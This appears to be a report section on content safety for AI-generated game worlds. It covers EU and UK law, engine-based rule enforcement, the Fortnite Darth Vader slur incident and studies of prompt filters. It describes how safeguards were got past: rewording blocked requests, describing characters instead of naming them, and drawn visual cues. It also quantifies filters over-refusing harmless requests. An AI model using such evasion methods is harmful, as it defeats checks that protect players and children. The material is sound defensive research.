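A replay feature or a button for saving clips would break the first condition, and on a strict reading so would footage that an operator keeps to investigate complaints. It is unclear whether a player's own recording software counts. Under the second condition, the Commission judges feasibility by the technology available for that kind of system, not by the particular company's resources, although providers may take costs into account. An operator that runs a safety classifier on its frames may struggle to argue that a watermark is not feasible. The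 guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The deadlines have now passed. When it approved the code, the European Commission (2026) confirmed that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Newer systems had no such delay. Providers that sign the code have also promised a common way to detect one another's watermarks by 2 February 2027. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, but providers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way. The Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

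### When a generated scene counts as user content

Laws on online platforms mostly deal with material that users supply. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosting services must process notices of illegal content. The European Commission points out that labelling content as AI-generated does not affect whether it is illegal. Very large platforms must also assess and reduce wider risks, such as disinformation, and can do so partly by prominently marking realistic fakes, whether or not AI made them. A gallery where players publish clips is clearly a hosting service. It is harder to call the operator a hosting service when its model generates a scene for a single player, even if the player wrote the prompt.

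*AI chatbots and online regulation*, from the British regulator Ofcom, explains that the Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. AI-generated content counts as user content once users share it on such a service. In games, the Act applies to what players say and share in chats, lobbies and livestreams, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom issues guidance about Online Safety Act in video gaming context*. It doesn't apply to what the studio publishes, unless that is pornography. A generated scene could therefore be outside the Act until the player who sees it posts a clip.

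In shared sessions, it is disputed whether the model's output counts as user content. Suppose one player types "a dragon attacks the village" and four others watch it happen. The typed text is user content, but the generated dragon may not be. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* argues that output from a chatbot under the provider's control isn't user-generated, even on a service where users share other things. On that reading, the operator's duties would cover the typed request but not the dragon. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* says Ofcom has indicated that AI-generated content is probably covered already, though doubts have remained.

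Ministers could settle part of the dispute under the Crime and Policing Act, which, according to Clyde & Co, lets them make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects the government to use its new powers through secondary legislation. Because the power concerns illegal content, it wouldn't by itself cover a scene that is merely too violent for a child.

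The law firm Wiggin (2026) says Ofcom will report by January 2027 on how children use app stores and how well the stores check ages. The government will then consider whether to give app stores duties of their own under the Act.

### Sexual images of children and of real people

An operator can tolerate a low rate of excessive sword fighting but no sexual images of children, and EU law now also holds providers responsible for systems that can make such images. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, or realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*.

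A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system for generating the banned material. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a provider of a general-purpose product also breaks the ban if two conditions are met: people can foreseeably and repeatably get such material from the product without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and correct reported misuse. A world model that turns uploaded photographs into scenes needs particular care, since a player can supply the face of a classmate or an actor.

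The regulation lists examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and letting people report it. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the system from generating the material or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood that it will. A single failure doesn't automatically make the system unlawful, but the operator must still correct misuse that it observes or learns about. The same conduct may also be a crime under national law.

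Nobody has officially specified what "sufficiently" means in practice. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's prohibitions don't cover the new prohibitions. An operator should keep evidence of what it tested, what it found and how quickly it fixed each failure, because a regulator will otherwise have little basis for judging the safeguards.

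A cartoon style doesn't guarantee that a game complies with the regulation. The rule on intimate images of real people applies only to realistic depictions, but the regulation takes its definition of child sexual abuse material from an older directive and doesn't add a realism requirement to it.

The ban also affects testing, because a tester who checks this safeguard may generate the illegal material. Where national law provides a defence, the regulation allows legitimate red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a system's safeguards. The operator must confirm that this defence exists in each country before the tests begin.

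In Britain, the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, contains criminal offences aimed at AI tools that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images. Both individuals and companies can commit these offences, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. Offences often take effect some time after the Act that creates them becomes law, so an operator has to check the start date of each one.

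### A world sold in Germany and Britain

Suppose that a small studio builds an online fantasy adventure on another company's world model and sells it on Steam in Germany and Britain. Players explore the world together, type events and talk to generated characters. A button saves the last 30 seconds of play and posts the clip to the studio's public gallery. These duties are reasonably settled:

| Who | Duty | Basis |
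|---|---|---|
| Studio | Declare live-generated content, describe the guardrails and exclude explicit sexual content | Steam's rules, both countries |
| Studio | Tell players on screen that they are interacting with AI | AI Act, Germany |
| Studio | Mark saved clips and provide a way to detect the marks | AI Act, Germany |
| Studio | Maintain safeguards against child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people | AI Act, Germany |
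| Studio, as host of the gallery | Process notices of illegal clips | Digital Services Act, Germany |
| Studio, as host of the gallery | Protect users from illegal clips and children from harmful ones | Online Safety Act, Britain |
| Valve | Check the survey answers before release and assess customers' reports | Valve's own procedures |

Valve's role under the AI Act is small as long as it only distributes the game. The Commission encourages companies in that position to preserve AI marks but doesn't treat them as deployers. Players who use the game privately have no duties under the Act, though criminal law still applies to them.

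The studio would have a weak case for marking only the clips and not the live picture, because players can use the clip button to record any moment of play. Marking every frame avoids that dispute, if the watermark can be added in the time available for each frame. The AI Act doesn't require marking for players in Britain, but running a separate unmarked version for them would probably take more work than it saved.

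British law is less clear about the shared sessions. If the studio accepts Taylor Wessing's reading, it could moderate what players type and post and leave the generated scenes out of its Online Safety Act work. Including the scenes in its risk assessment would be safer, because the studio has to check them anyway to keep its age rating, and ministers may soon extend the rules to illegal AI output.

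The model's supplier may already add a watermark and filter sexual content. The studio can rely on that watermark but must still show that the marking complies. If it fails to do so, the maximum fine is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a studio with an annual turnover of €2 million could pay up to €60,000.

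DLA Piper warns that each company in a supply chain may assume another is handling the marks, with the result that nobody does. The studio's contract should therefore state who adds the watermark, who signs the clips and who runs the detector. It should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model or its filters, because the studio's declaration to Valve describes guardrails that the supplier can switch off.

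## Keeping rules and events outside the image generator

A studio has to decide how much of the world the neural model controls before it can promise that its safeguards work. For example, a game for younger players might have a rule that no character dies. In a conventional game, the engine stores every character's health, so a programmer can enforce this rule with a line or two of code. A generated world may have no stored health value for the code to change.

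### Three designs

In a video-only design, the video model determines everything that happens in the game. *AlayaWorld* (2026), a paper from the research group Alaya Lab, describes a system of this kind in which players explore, fight, cast spells and summon monsters. The model learned how things behave from videos, not from written rules. It receives actions such as spells as text, which the system can replace at the start of each new chunk of video. The system also keeps a 3D cache of places the player has seen, but the cache mainly stores fixed scenery and doesn't record whether a character is alive. The operator can edit the text input but has to examine the generated images to find out what happened.

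In a planned design, a language model plans the events and the video model draws them. Genie 4 works at least partly this way, with Gemini models as the planners. In a robotics demonstration on Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a multi-step plan for a task, and Genie 4 received the steps as text captions as it rendered the scene. If plans take the same form in a game, software can check the text of each planned event before the event appears on screen. A studio that rents the model can run this check only if the supplier lets it see the plans.

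In an engine-based design, ordinary software holds the world state and applies the rules, and the video model only draws the result. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which the company Skywork AI and several universities developed and released in October 2026.

### How Matrix-Game 4.0 works

Zhang and colleagues moved the game's rules and events out of the video model for practical reasons. When a video model has to keep track of the world by itself, nothing outside it corrects its mistakes, so small errors build up. It also has to store more and more old frames. Players can do little except walk around, because the model has no firm rules or goals. The team doesn't list content control as a reason, but the separation helps with that too.

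With the game running, each step goes as follows:

1. The player presses a key, and the engine updates the world state, which includes positions, health, inventory and progress in quests.
2. The engine draws a crude version of the scene, called a proxy. The sky is black, the ground is a grey checkerboard, buildings are plain boxes and people are figures made of blocks.
3. Software looks up which objects are visible and what state each is in, then writes a caption from a template.
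4. The video model combines the proxy and the caption with recent frames and a few reference frames, and produces four detailed frames.

A coding agent, a language model that writes software, runs alongside this loop. It turns a player's request, such as a shield that breaks after enough hits, into game code that the engine runs.

The whole system runs at 60 frames a second in 480p on one consumer graphics card and shows the effect of a key press after 112 milliseconds. In its fastest setting, the model generates four frames in 48 milliseconds, and they take 67 milliseconds to play. That leaves about 19 milliseconds for every four frames to do other work on the same card, such as checking the finished frames.

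### "No character dies" in each design

Suppose that a player attacks a guard at a castle gate, in a game that uses the 12 setting.

In a video-only world, the operator can add "the guard survives" to the text, but the model draws whatever its training makes likely, so a guard struck with a sword may well fall and lie still. Nothing records whether he is dead or unconscious, and a viewer might not be able to tell. If the player leaves and returns after the model's memory has lapsed, the guard may be back on his feet or missing. The operator can enforce the rule only by checking whether the frames appear to show a death.

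A language model used as a planner might write that the guard staggers, drops his spear and gives up. A separate checker can read this sentence before the video model draws the scene, and reject any version in which he dies. A sentence is usually easier to judge than a run of frames. But the video model may still draw the guard collapsing, and the next plan may then wrongly assume that he is standing. If the player's key presses go straight to the video model, a sword blow might never pass through the planner.

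In an engine-based world, the guard has a health value $h$. When a blow does damage $d$, the engine calculates

$$h' = \max(1,\ h-d)$$

and marks the guard as surrendered if the result is 1. A guard with 10 points of health who takes 15 points of damage is left with 1 and kneels. His health can't reach zero, whatever the player does and whichever model draws the scene. The programmer has to send every source of harm through this calculation, including falls, fire and drowning, and make sure that no other code removes the guard from the world. Ordinary software tests can check both.

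The stored state also helps with the context rules in an age specification. In the earlier bandit example, hitting someone who had surrendered counted as level 4 violence, and the frame checker needed the previous ten seconds to recognise it. The engine already has the guard's surrender stored, so it can ignore the player's attack button.

The content of the image is less certain. The video model receives a kneeling figure made of blocks and a caption about a guard who has surrendered, and it fills in the rest. Zhang and colleagues write that the model "adds what the proxy omits", and in their tests it turned flat blocks into stone walls and added smoke and sparks to fights. It could also add blood to the guard's tunic, which would be level 3 content in a 12-rated game even though the engine had enforced every rule.

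Training the video model on bloodless games wouldn't rule out blood, because Zhang and colleagues started from Wan2.2, a general video generator. Blood that appeared once could persist, because the model's cache holds the latest 20 chunks, or 1.3 seconds of play, and the system may retrieve an older frame as a reference when the player returns to the same place. They list more precise visual control as future work. Their evaluation covers speed and how well the pictures follow the proxy, but doesn't test for unwanted content.

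Some existing rules depend on both game state and appearance. In August 2025, Epic Games (2025) began to let Fortnite creators use blood-like effects on fantasy creatures, as long as the effects look unrealistic, for example because they aren't red. The effects remain banned on human-like characters. An engine can ensure that only a fantasy creature triggers the effect, but in a system like Matrix-Game the video model determines the final colour.

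Other rules divide in similar ways:

| Rule | Video-only | Planned | Engine-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can attack a child | Recognise the child and the attack in the frames | Reject plans that contain such an attack, then check the frames | Ignore the attack, but check that the model hasn't drawn an adult as a child |
| At most ten minutes of fighting an hour | Estimate from the frames | Estimate from plans and frames | Count exactly |
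| A locked door stays locked | Repeat the instruction and check the frames | Repeat it in each plan and check the frames | Block the player at the door |
| No blood on screen | Check the frames | Check the frames | Check the frames |

### Worlds that grow during play

An engine can apply rules only to things it has on record, which is a problem when a world keeps expanding. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a player who opens a door with nothing defined behind it. The coding agent might propose to the engine a storage room with a locked iron chest. The engine then adds the chest to the world and determines from then on whether it can open. An operator could insert a check between the proposal and the engine to reject, for example, a torture chamber before the video model draws it.

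*ONEIRA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a table of each object's label, position, size, orientation and state. A coding agent plans what happens to these objects, software updates the table, and a video model draws the scene. When exploration reveals something new, however, the video model draws it first, and the system then finds it in the frames and adds it to the table. A rule applied to the table could stop a player from using a gruesome object, but the player would already have seen it. Drawing new things first makes the world more open, because the video model can invent things that no planner proposed.

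A coding agent can also change the game's rules. In one Matrix-Game demonstration, the agent added health to a shooter and made the game end when health reached zero. The same change would break the central rule of a game where nobody may die. The operator therefore has to keep the health calculation in code that the agent can use but can't edit, and test each change before the engine loads it. Even then, the agent might write a spell that permanently removes guards without changing their health, so the protected code would also need a rule against permanent removal.

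### Evidence from walls

Some limits on behaviour can be imposed without an engine. Players of generated worlds can often walk through walls, a problem that Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied in *Non-penetrating World Models*. They left the weights of six open-source generators unchanged and added a small network to each. The network has fewer than two million parameters and uses the generator's internal numerical states to predict whether a move will hit something.

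To train the network, the team replayed 729 videos from the conventional game engine Unreal through the generators. Unreal has an exact map of every scene, so software could calculate which of 34 possible moves were safe at each point. During play, the network lets safe commands through and replaces an unsafe one with the safe move closest to what the player wanted, such as sliding along the wall. In "collision mode", it makes this decision during the first denoising pass of a new chunk, and the generator repeats that pass if the command changes.

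The test used 100 routes through new scenes. On each one, the player's commands led into an obstacle for five seconds, and the team counted a violation if the video showed the player going through it or the obstacle disappearing. Averages across the six generators were:

| Method | Routes with a violation |
|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 74% |
| Text instruction to stop or slide | about 75% |
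| Depth-based guard that halts the player | about 10% |
| Added network in collision mode | 16% |

The text instruction failed even though it included the obstacle's name, side and distance. The halting guard, which estimates depth from the decoded frames, had fewer violations than the added network but made movement worse. On the generator LingBot-World 2.0, it reproduced only 2% of the sliding that Unreal would have allowed, compared with 19% in collision mode. It also increased generation time on that model by 27%, compared with 18%.

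The 16% average combines results that vary widely between generators. Violations fell from 86% to 3% on Echo-WM, but only from 95% to 40% on Hy-Nomas. The network also mistakenly changed safe commands. In a separate test of single decisions, collision mode changed between 4% and 49% of them, depending on the generator. Most of these changes were probably small, since at least 92% of the videos on clear routes showed no early stop or retreat.

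The results are partly encouraging for an operator with a video-only world, because the generators' internal states contained information about walls that the pictures did not reflect, and a small addition could make use of it. The text instruction failed, which is a reason not to rely on a sentence such as "the guard survives", although a model might follow that sentence better than one about walls.

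### Why cruelty is harder

Software could label the walls in every training example because a wall's position on the map isn't a matter of opinion. But people have to label cruelty, and they will disagree about some scenes. Sexual conduct raises the same problem, and the most serious examples, those involving children, are illegal to create.

Whether an act is cruel also depends on what happened earlier, as with the bandit who knelt. A generator has to represent walls reasonably well to draw a room from different angles. It may also represent whether someone has surrendered or consented, but the wall experiment gives no evidence of that. Researchers could test this by applying the same method to a set of labelled scenes.

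Correcting the player's movement would not be enough either. One generated character might attack another while the player stands still, and there would be no command to replace. Dai and colleagues' routes also used fixed commands, but some players will keep trying new ways to get a forbidden scene. A failure rate that is tolerable for walls would be too high here. The example 12 setting allows one incident in 1,000 hours of play, while the best of these methods still failed on about one deliberate attempt in ten.

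### Characters that speak

Dialogue is easier to check than pictures if the system writes it before speaking it. A language model writes the reply, a filter checks the text, and a speech model then voices it. The player hears nothing until the check is finished, but a short pause before an answer is natural in conversation. Fortnite generated dialogue as text before speech in May 2025, but the result was still embarrassing.

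On 16 May, Epic Games added a Darth Vader to Fortnite who could talk with players. Kotaku reported that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote his replies and an ElevenLabs model voiced them. The voice was James Earl Jones's. Jones had died the year before, and his family had approved the project. According to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025), the update went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time. By 8:30, players were sharing a clip in which Vader repeated a streamer's swear word while telling her off for using it. In another clip, which appeared about 40 minutes later, he said an anti-gay slur after a question about a word that also has an innocent meaning.

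Epic had already built instructions and filters to prevent harmful replies, it told Game File in *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*. Someone who examined the game's code found bans on sexual language, politics and several other subjects. Epic announced a fix for the swearing at 11:19 a.m. and said it had made the fix within 30 minutes of the incident, according to a statement quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. It made another fix for the slur. Epic also told Game File that Vader would leave a player's squad after repeated attempts to make him break the rules, and that the player couldn't recruit him again in that session. The feature was off for children unless a parent allowed it.

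In both clips, the language model's replies fit the conversation. It quoted a word to condemn it in one and answered a question about vocabulary in the other. General instructions about good behaviour do little to prevent this kind of failure. Checking the text against a list of forbidden words before it was voiced would probably have stopped the first clip, whatever the reason for the word. But word lists block some innocent uses and miss some offensive ones. PC Gamer also mentions a joke name that looks harmless in writing but sounds rude aloud, so a speech filter has to account for how the text will sound.

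Epic has since made talking characters available to people who build their own Fortnite games, or islands. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) set the public release date and announced ready-made personalities for 36 Fortnite characters, some of which developers can't edit. For other characters, a developer writes instructions and a list of facts. Epic also applies its own filters. For example, if a player mentions self-harm, the character recommends professional help, according to Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) bars developers from creating romantic partners or characters that give medical or mental health guidance.

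The most useful control may be limiting what a conversation can change. Developers can have the language model return a fixed kind of value, such as a mission's status, which the game's code then reads. In Epic Games' example, a player has to reach a certain level and persuade a character before the city gates open. If the code checks the level itself, a player who persuades the character still can't get in before reaching that level. Epic's *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* adds that the conversation is cleared after each round, so a player who has manipulated a character has to start again.

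Under its privacy rules, Epic receives a text log when a player reports a character but otherwise doesn't store transcripts, which makes failures harder to count. Reports cover only what players notice and choose to send, so an operator with the same policy would need separate test conversations to estimate how often its characters say something forbidden.

Genie 4 is a harder case because the world model generates sound along with the picture. Unless the operator can get the words as text first, it has to transcribe the speech and delay the sound until it has checked them. Even a planned line may come out differently. Google DeepMind describes the accuracy of live audio as an area of continuing research. An operator that needs strict control over speech could keep the world model's characters silent and voice them through a separate text-based system, though their lip movements might not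 match.

### What authored rules cost

A rule about guards needs software that defines what a guard is. Matrix-Game 4.0 trained a separate video model for each game, using 1,712 hours of paired footage from four scenes, and demonstrated shooters and driving games. Genie 4's users can ask for a river valley made entirely of stained glass, but in Matrix-Game a person or coding agent would first have to build that valley, and the video model might draw it badly because it had never trained on anything similar.

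The same limit applies to what players can do. If a player offers the guard a bowl of soup and the engine has no soup, nothing happens, whereas a video-only model might show him eating it. The coding agent can add soup to the game on request, but the operator then has new code to test, and players may also ask for things like poison.

Engine-based systems can also be slow. Zhang and colleagues compare their system with four others that draw worlds from code or game engines. They put the delays of those four at half a second to ten seconds, all on data-centre hardware. The comparison is rough because they estimated several of the delays from the time taken to generate a chunk.

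An operator needs to store in the engine only the facts that its age specification mentions, such as which characters are children, who has surrendered and how long a fight has lasted. The video model can generate the rest, such as the weather and what is on the tavern tables. A game for seven-year-olds will probably need more of its world in the engine than one for adults, because rules cover more of what happens in it.

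## Screening what players type, upload and change

In any design, players' requests eventually reach the video model or its planner, and the operator can check them first. The usual tool is a prompt filter, a classifier that accepts or refuses a request before the model generates anything. The filter that Cao and colleagues tested took only about 0.04 seconds per request, roughly the time Genie 3 has to generate one frame. But a prompt filter checks only the request, and the world model may generate something the player didn't ask for.

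### Where requests enter

In Project Genie, a player starts by describing an environment and a character. A filter can check the whole text at this point, and it has plenty of time because generating the world takes a few moments anyway. It can catch a named person or a plainly described act, but it can't predict what the model will add. Some of the text may also take effect only later. Google's *Create new worlds in Project Genie with these 4 tips* suggests describing how the character moves and what effect it has, such as a puff of smoke each time it hops. The smoke appears only when the player makes the character hop, so the first picture needn't show it.

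Google lets players pick a Street View location, currently only in the United States, or roll dice for a surprise world instead of typing. The operator of a game for young children could offer only a short list of starting places and events. The operator could then test each option many times before any child used it, which is impossible with free text.

A player can also upload a picture, which a classifier can check for nudity, gore, children and the faces of real people. Google mentions precautions for protecting minors and for uploaded photos of people but doesn't describe them. The operator has to check the picture and the text together, because each can be harmless alone. For example, a photo of a classmate combined with "she falls down the stairs" shows a real child getting hurt.

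The next thing to screen is the preview, a still image of the world. Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'* reports that Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro draws it, and Genie 3 takes over only when play begins. Ordinary image moderation works on a still image, which also shows things that the text only implied. Players can add, change or remove elements before they start exploring, so the operator has to check the version they finally accept. Even a clean preview guarantees little about the world, since Google warns that Genie 3 doesn't always follow prompts or images closely.

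Players' text edits during play are often short, and their meaning depends on the scene. "The other one falls too" might refer to a vase or a person. A filter therefore needs the opening text, the earlier edits that still apply and some description of what is on screen. If a language model plans events, the filter needs those plans too. The filter has some time to decide, because the game can continue with the old text in the meantime. A player will hardly notice if rain starts half a second late, though the same delay after a key press would be irritating.

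A filter cannot classify movement inputs by content, because the key for walking forward is the same in a meadow and on a battlefield. The operator can only decide which actions to offer. Google's help page lists keys for walking, jumping or ascending, and turning the camera, but none for attacking, so a player who wants a fight has to ask for it in words, which a filter can check. But the player's movements still determine what comes into view, and they can lead the model to generate content that nobody asked for.

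### Project Genie's first days

Jay Peters, a reporter at The Verge, got access to Project Genie shortly before Google opened it to subscribers in January 2026. Kotaku reports that he made playable imitations of *Super Mario 64* and *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*, and a mixture of two *Metroid Prime* games. Peters was surprised when the hero in the Zelda world opened a paraglider, and he thought the model had probably learned this from videos of people jumping and gliding in the real game.

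Peters then tried a prompt based on *Kingdom Hearts*, a series in which Disney characters appear alongside characters from other games, and Project Genie refused it. When he replaced the characters' names with descriptions, it produced a preview containing close likenesses of Donald Duck, Goofy and three others, but the system blocked him when he tried to enter the world. Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) quotes his account.

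Shortly before Peters published his article, Google also stopped Project Genie from generating *Super Mario 64* worlds, citing the "interests of third-party content providers". Peters asked Google why it had allowed imitations of Nintendo's games but not Disney's. Google replied that the prototype was designed to follow users' prompts and that the company was monitoring closely and listening to feedback. By then other users were posting worlds in the style of Harry Potter and Grand Theft Auto. ScreenHub's *Google’s Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* reports that rights holders were having some clips removed.

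Google hasn't explained which checks ran at which stage. Most likely, the first check was triggered by the names, and a later one detected the characters in the preview or assessed the picture and text together. Either way, the later check could use the picture, which the first one didn't have. A picture of Donald Duck is easier to identify than a description of a duck in a sailor's jacket, which could fit many characters.

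The paraglider would have been harder to catch before play. Peters apparently hadn't asked for it, so a filter on his text couldn't have blocked it, and a preview could have shown it only if the hero was already using it. An operator that wanted to exclude it would have needed to check the frames during play.

The Nintendo worlds got through for a simpler reason, which is that no check seems to have covered them until Google changed its rules. Adding stages doesn't help if they all leave out the same thing. But using filters allowed Google to restrict the Mario worlds within days of the launch, or sooner, without retraining Genie 3. The dispute was about copyright, but an operator would use the same stages to enforce an age rating.

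### Requests that name the harm

Cao and colleagues tested a prompt filter by giving a video language model the text of each request and asking whether to refuse it. They also ran the requests through the generator, Self-Forcing, without the filter to see what it would produce. Their automatic labeller then classified each result as harmful or harmless.

The filter blocked 366 of 374 openly harmful requests (97.9%) and none of the 225 requests for everyday scenes. The eight harmful requests it missed produced nothing that the labeller flagged. About half of the harmful requests began with an ordinary place and turned harmful later, but this rarely got them past the filter. A studio that lets players type freely without a filter would therefore give up a lot of protection that takes little effort. It may have to add the filter itself, since the released code for Self-Forcing contains no safety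 check.

The filter refused none of the 225 harmless requests, which is a good result, but a sample of that size can't rule out a true refusal rate of about 1.3%. The requests also came from sets of ordinary video prompts, so they don't show how the filter treats requests in a game with sword fights.

The filter did much worse on rephrased requests. Cao and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the 366 blocked requests and resubmitted them to the same filter, which accepted 2.2% after one attempt, 24.9% within four and 42.1% within eight. This weakness is general to filters trained on language, because they respond partly to wording, while the generator responds to the scene the words describe.

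Of the 154 reworded requests that the filter accepted, 52 (about a third) produced any harmful frames. Those 52 make up 14% of the requests that the filter had originally blocked. Average exposure was 14.93 frames, compared with 46.25 for the openly harmful set. Rewording seems to remove some of the harm along with the words that the filter recognises.

These rates are a reason to limit how often an account can retry after a refusal, since a player who gets one more attempt is far less likely to get past the filter than one who gets eight. The limit won't stop everyone, because some kinds of rewording worked much better than others, and a player who already knows a good one needs few attempts.

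### Requests that don't name it

Cao and colleagues also wrote requests that never state the harm. Some imply it, some combine harmless details into an unsafe whole, and some start with an ordinary scene that changes into something unspecified. Another group is plainly harmless but concerns a risky subject: an amateur boxing match, a slaughterhouse filmed for a report on the food industry, or a life drawing class. The results, with the everyday scenes for comparison, were:

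| Type of request | Number | Blocked by the filter | Harm in the unfiltered video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implies the harm | 150 | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Harmless details, unsafe together | 132 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Ordinary scene that changes | 97 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Harmless, risky subject | 130 | 20.8% | 23.8% |
| Everyday scene | 225 | 0% | 2.7% |

The filter blocked 21.8% of the 509 requests in the first four rows. Cao and colleagues describe all 509 as written with an unsafe intention, but 130 of them were harmless. Of the other 379, the filter blocked 84 (22%), so nearly four in five suggestive requests got through. However, only about 20% of the 379 led to a harmful video.

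The requests about risky subjects produced harmful content slightly more often than the suggestive ones did, even though the people who wrote them hadn't asked for any. Better rules about wording can't solve this problem, because there is nothing wrong with asking for a boxing match. The generator adds the blood, presumably because many of its training videos contained some. Cao and colleagues attribute the 2.7% rate of harmful content for everyday scenes to their labeller's mistakes, which leaves about 21 percentage points of the rate for risky subjects that come from the subject.

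Part of that difference depends on how one defines harm. A life drawing class usually has a nude model, so an accurate picture of the class may count as a violation. A documentary maker would object to that label, but the operator of a game rated 12 would probably agree with it. A fantasy adventure contains many subjects that raise the same problem, including battles, butchers' stalls and field hospitals. The clips in the experiment lasted only five seconds, while a player may spend ten minutes on a battlefield.

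The 8.3% for combined details is a particular concern for live editing. The filter missed most of these requests even when it had all the details in one text. In a game, a player may add the details minutes apart, so a filter that receives each edit separately has even less evidence. It is safer to keep a running description of the world and submit all of it to the filter whenever something changes.

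Longer text can also lead a filter to flag harmless requests. When a request that implied harm opened with a benign scene, the filter blocked it 64.0% of the time, compared with 24.0% without the scene. The extra blocking was useful here because the requests implied harm, but it suggests that the filter may block some players more often for describing their worlds at length.

### When the text changes during play

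In another 360 streams, Cao and colleagues replaced the text at the second or third of seven chunks. Harm appeared in 33.8% of the streams that switched to an unsafe request, and in 5.0% of those that switched to another harmless one. A filter that checks only the opening text misses the new text, so the operator has to run it again for every edit.

The 5.0% is somewhat higher than the 2.7% for everyday scenes, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the difference could be chance. There is no good evidence that changing the text causes harm by itself.

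Openly harmful opening requests produced harm in 78% of streams. Unsafe edits did so much less often, probably because the cached state still contained the harmless opening and only about four seconds of video remained after the change. The lower rate therefore offers little reassurance about a game that continues for minutes. If harm can develop gradually, an operator investigating a bad scene should check earlier edits as well as the most recent one.

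If the filter wrongly accepts an edit, the operator can still detect the result in the generated video. The unsafe edits led to an average exposure of 10.93 frames without a safeguard and 1.48 frames when a video language model inspected every chunk.

### Instructions drawn on a picture

Many image-to-video models treat marks on an uploaded picture, such as arrows or sketches, as instructions. A filter that checks the picture as a still may miss the harm in an arrow that the model will turn into movement. In *VPA-Guard*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected 452 harmful requests that use such marks, along with 45 harmless ones.

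By their measure, between 75% and 100% of the harmful requests succeeded on four commercial generators without an added defence. Those figures overstate the harm because they count videos with less than moderate harm as successes. The average severity was 2.1 on a scale where 0 means the model refused, 1 means safe and 3 means moderate harm.

VPA-Guard, their defence, works in four steps:

1. A database stores 42 example attacks, each with a written explanation of how the picture and text lead to harm.
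2. When a request arrives, one encoder converts the picture into numbers and another converts the text. The system uses these to find the most similar examples.
3. It adds the explanations to the request. It also tells the video model to refuse if the picture and text together imply a harmful action, and to carry out routine edits as usual.
4. If the result is still harmful, a vision-language model works out why the defence failed and adds a new example to the database.

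The defence cut the average success rate from 89% to 50%, a fall of about 39 percentage points. Sun and colleagues report the relative reduction, 44.2%. Their harmfulness score, which also accounts for severity, fell by 73.4%, so many of the remaining videos were probably milder. That score is less certain than the success rate because the AI judge's ratings of video harm correlated only moderately with those of human experts, at 0.55. For text prompts, the correlation was 0.95.

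The defence's main weakness was against marks that control the camera. It reduced the success rate of these attacks by only 6.6% on average, and on Google's Veo 3.1 the rate rose. This weakness matters for games because players normally control the camera. The 42 examples were also chosen to cover every attack format and harm category in the benchmark, so the results are weak evidence of how the defence would handle unfamiliar attacks.

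VPA-Guard refused an average of 12.8% of the harmless edits, or about six of the 45. With so few edits, the true rate for one generator could plausibly be from 6% to 26%. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the generators refused the same edits without VPA-Guard, so some of these refusals may come from the generators' own safeguards.

All four generators return finished clips, and the defence depends on the generator understanding an instruction to refuse. A small streaming model probably can't do that and would draw something anyway. The operator could instead give the picture, the text and the stored explanations to a separate vision-language model and wait for its decision before play starts, when a delay of a few seconds is acceptable.

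A game may not need to interpret arrows and scribbles on an uploaded picture. Sun and colleagues warn that suppressing visual cues can interfere with legitimate editing, which is a serious drawback in a video-making tool. But if a game uses the picture only to set the scene, players lose very little when the operator removes the marks or asks for a clean picture.

The fourth step needs supervision in either case. If the system misdiagnoses a failure and stores a bad example, it may start refusing harmless requests that resemble it. The operator should test each new example on a set of harmless pictures before using it.

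### Harmless requests that a filter refuses

Operators can easily miss over-blocking because it is concentrated in certain subjects. Cao and colleagues' filter refused 27 of the 130 requests about boxing, slaughterhouses and life drawing but none of the everyday requests, so a test using only everyday requests would have found no over-blocking.

Suppose a game receives 10,000 opening requests a day, of which 9,000 are everyday scenes, 900 are harmless but concern a risky subject, and 100 are openly harmful. At the measured rates, the filter refuses 98 of the harmful requests and 187 of the harmless ones, so about two in three refusals affect a player who did nothing wrong. Without a filter, the 900 requests on risky subjects would lead to about 214 harmful scenes. Even if each of the 187 refusals of harmless requests prevented one of these scenes, 27 would remain, compared with at most two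 from the openly harmful requests, so most of the harm that gets past the filter would come from innocent players.

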